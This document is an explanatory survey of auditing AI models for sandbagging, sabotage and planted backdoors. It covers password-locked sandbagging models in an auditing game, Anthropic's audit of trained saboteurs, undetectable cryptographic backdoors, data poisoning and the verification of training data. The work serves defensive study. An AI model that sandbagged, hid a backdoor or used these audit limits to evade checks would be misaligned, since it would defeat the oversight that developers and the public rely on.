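One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, performing below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three always performed to their full ability, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a second team of three or four people, had to identify which models were sandbagging.

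| Phase | Time | Main methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | Reading answers, varying prompts, examining activations | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 80 person-hours | Training the models further on a few correct answers | 2 of 5 |

Flipping a coin for each of the five models would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. In the first phase, the auditors accused all three clean models and missed one sandbagger. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger, but the clean models' odd habits also triggered them. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give reliable error rates.

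Further training worked best. Training on one correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full ability. But further training also improved some of the clean models, so the auditors still couldn't tell which models had been sandbagging.

An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could become doesn't need to establish whether it was hiding abilities, because the score after training is enough. OpenAI further trained gpt-oss for the same purpose. But the training must use correct examples of the task being tested. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models on other tasks, the hidden abilities stayed hidden. Models that underperform strategically might also resist training more than these, which had only learned to underperform until given a password.

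Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five models. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag the two benign ones. Anthropic had not trained these three to conceal their sabotage, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the audit would catch a model trained to deceive.

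### Backdoors that an auditor cannot detect

Better tools might find more of these planted behaviours. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical tool can detect.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and sees nothing wrong.

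Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the altered model from an honest one. Suppose an auditor receives one of the two at random and has to say which it is. For an undetectable backdoor,

chance of a correct answer ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is so small that the auditor might as well guess. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take impractically long, such as trying every possible key.

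They describe two main ways to plant such a backdoor. The first adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the application contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. An auditor who can only send applications would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. This method works on any model, but the proof doesn't cover auditors who read the weights, since they might notice the added check.

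The other way is undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. Some training methods begin by drawing a large set of random numbers. The attacker instead draws numbers with a secret pattern, then trains the model honestly on the agreed data. To notice the pattern, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

This stronger proof covers only two simple types of model: those that use random Fourier features, where the random numbers turn each input into wave-like features, and networks with a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers, and training changes their weights extensively, so the pattern might not survive. If the cryptographic assumptions are right, the proof rules out an efficient test that would find every backdoor in every type of model. It doesn't settle whether someone could hide a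 backdoor this well in a large language model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for backdoors planted only by adding examples to the training data, labelled by whether they contain the trigger. The attacker's training process has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same process and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too complicated for such a defender to learn.

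Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender must already have examples of the trigger, which the weights don't supply. The argument would help investigators who had recorded several attacks more than an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as in the loan example.

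Some defences don't depend on finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having someone other than the developer supply the random numbers, or adding noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. They also show that a signature backdoor can survive a little more training, so that defence is less dependable.

### What fully open models let an auditor do

The training data and code of a fully open model, such as Olmo or the Swiss model Apertus, give an auditor three more ways to investigate.

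The auditor can search the training data for benchmark questions instead of inferring contamination from the model's probabilities. They could also search for documents that praise one company or repeat a strange phrase.

Auditors can also start from a suspicious answer and search the training data for the same words. If the model recommends an obscure product, a search for its name might lead to planted reviews. A match doesn't prove that those documents caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing elsewhere. This method also can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, because the model gives no suspicious answer before then.

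The third option is to repeat part of the training. If the developer has published intermediate versions of the model, the auditor can take one, train it on the next portion of the data and compare the result with the next published version. The two won't match exactly, but a large difference would need explaining.

Poisoned data is hard to find by reading, as Zingg and colleagues point out, because an attacker may need only a few documents. Suppose there are 250 among a billion, and the auditor reads a million chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance of seeing at least one is

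1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 0.22.

At a minute per document, one person working full-time would need about eight years to read the sample. The auditor would also have to recognise the document as poisoned, which may be difficult because attackers can disguise or even encrypt what they plant. Automated searches are much faster, but the auditor has to know what to search for.

Even fully open models often have training data that nobody can trace completely. Some developers publish lists of web addresses instead of the documents themselves, and the pages can change or disappear, as many of those listed in LAION-5B have. Apertus was trained partly on text written by other AI models, and a model can pick up undesirable traits from the model that wrote its training text. An auditor could read all the published data and still not know how that other model was made.

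### Checking that the published data is the real data

A dishonest developer could train a model on poisoned data and publish a clean version of the data. Zingg and colleagues review several ways to detect this, but none yet works well for the largest models.

| Method | What happens | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Partial retraining | The auditor repeats some of the training and compares the results | The match is only approximate, and the rest remains unchecked |
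| Proof-of-learning | The developer keeps evidence of the training for others to check | The evidence isn't robust enough against cheating |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves mathematically that it followed the stated process | The proof costs the developer too much |
| Verifiable training | The auditor repeats the training in a way that allows a reliable comparison | The largest success had about a billion weights, and the auditor's costs are high |
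| Attested training | The processor records what it ran and signs the record | So far it works only for small models and further training |

Attested training may become practical first, because NVIDIA has begun to build the necessary protection into its AI processors. It works as follows:

1. The developer loads the training code into a protected part of the processor.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
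3. The training code records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces.
4. The auditor compares this signed record with the published code, data and weights.

If the developer swaps the data afterwards, the hashes no longer match. The auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the developer, and trust that nobody has broken the protection. The full comparison requires the data, the code and the weights, so the public can make it only for a fully open model.

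A matching record would prove which data the developer used, but that data could still contain a backdoor. To make planting one harder, Zingg and colleagues suggest that developers publish a hash of a large pool of data, then use a public source of random numbers to select documents from it. A developer could not be sure that a few poisoned documents would be selected, so it would have to add more of them, which might make them easier to find.

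### Does more access help to find poisoned models?

Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and weights do not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models. This seems to contradict *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that auditors need access to a model's internals and to information about how the developer made it.

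Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without being able to read or change its code. An auditor can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor can search for failures more efficiently with the weights, and can trace a fault to its source with the data and documentation.

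Most of this is compatible with what Zingg and colleagues found. Casper and colleagues consider many kinds of fault, including bias, privacy leaks and mistakes that the developer would like to find. A poisoned model is a particularly hard case because someone has tried to hide the fault. Even when black-box access is not enough to find a backdoor, white-box access may not be enough either.

The disagreement is sharper with Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who write in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that an outside evaluator can discover "stealthy tampering or malicious implants" by studying how small changes to a model's inputs or weights affect its output. The results from AuditBench and the sandbagging game don't justify that much confidence. Tools that used the activations helped with some models but made the agent perform worse on others and contributed to false accusations.

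Zingg and colleagues slightly overstate how hard it is to find poisoned data. They cite the proof that backdoors can be undetectable, but the version that holds against an auditor who has the weights covers only much simpler models. They report that some detectors find poisoned models effectively, including detectors that use the weights, although these often fail when the harmful behaviour has no trigger. They also accept that open training code can reveal one kind of attack, in which the developer manipulates the order or selection of the data.

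The Anthropic experiment gives the best evidence that training data can help auditors. The teams that found the hidden objective depended on the data, as did the most successful AI agents. But Marks and colleagues gave the teams genuine samples. A developer who had planted an objective on purpose would be unlikely to publish the documents that revealed it, and an auditor of a large model has no reliable way to notice that they are missing.

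Open data is therefore most useful when the developer is honest and something has gone wrong by accident, as with LAION's dataset, or when an outsider has added poisoned documents without the developer's knowledge. Published data is much weaker evidence when the developer is dishonest, and an auditor would then want records the developer can't easily rewrite, such as those signed by the processor. Brundage and colleagues also argue that transparency isn't enough to establish trust, partly because important details are confidential, and they want auditors to see those details in private.

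Black-box tests are necessary even when an auditor has the weights and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it gives direct evidence of what the system does. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature in the activations, or a strange document in the data, still has to run the model to see whether it affects the answers.
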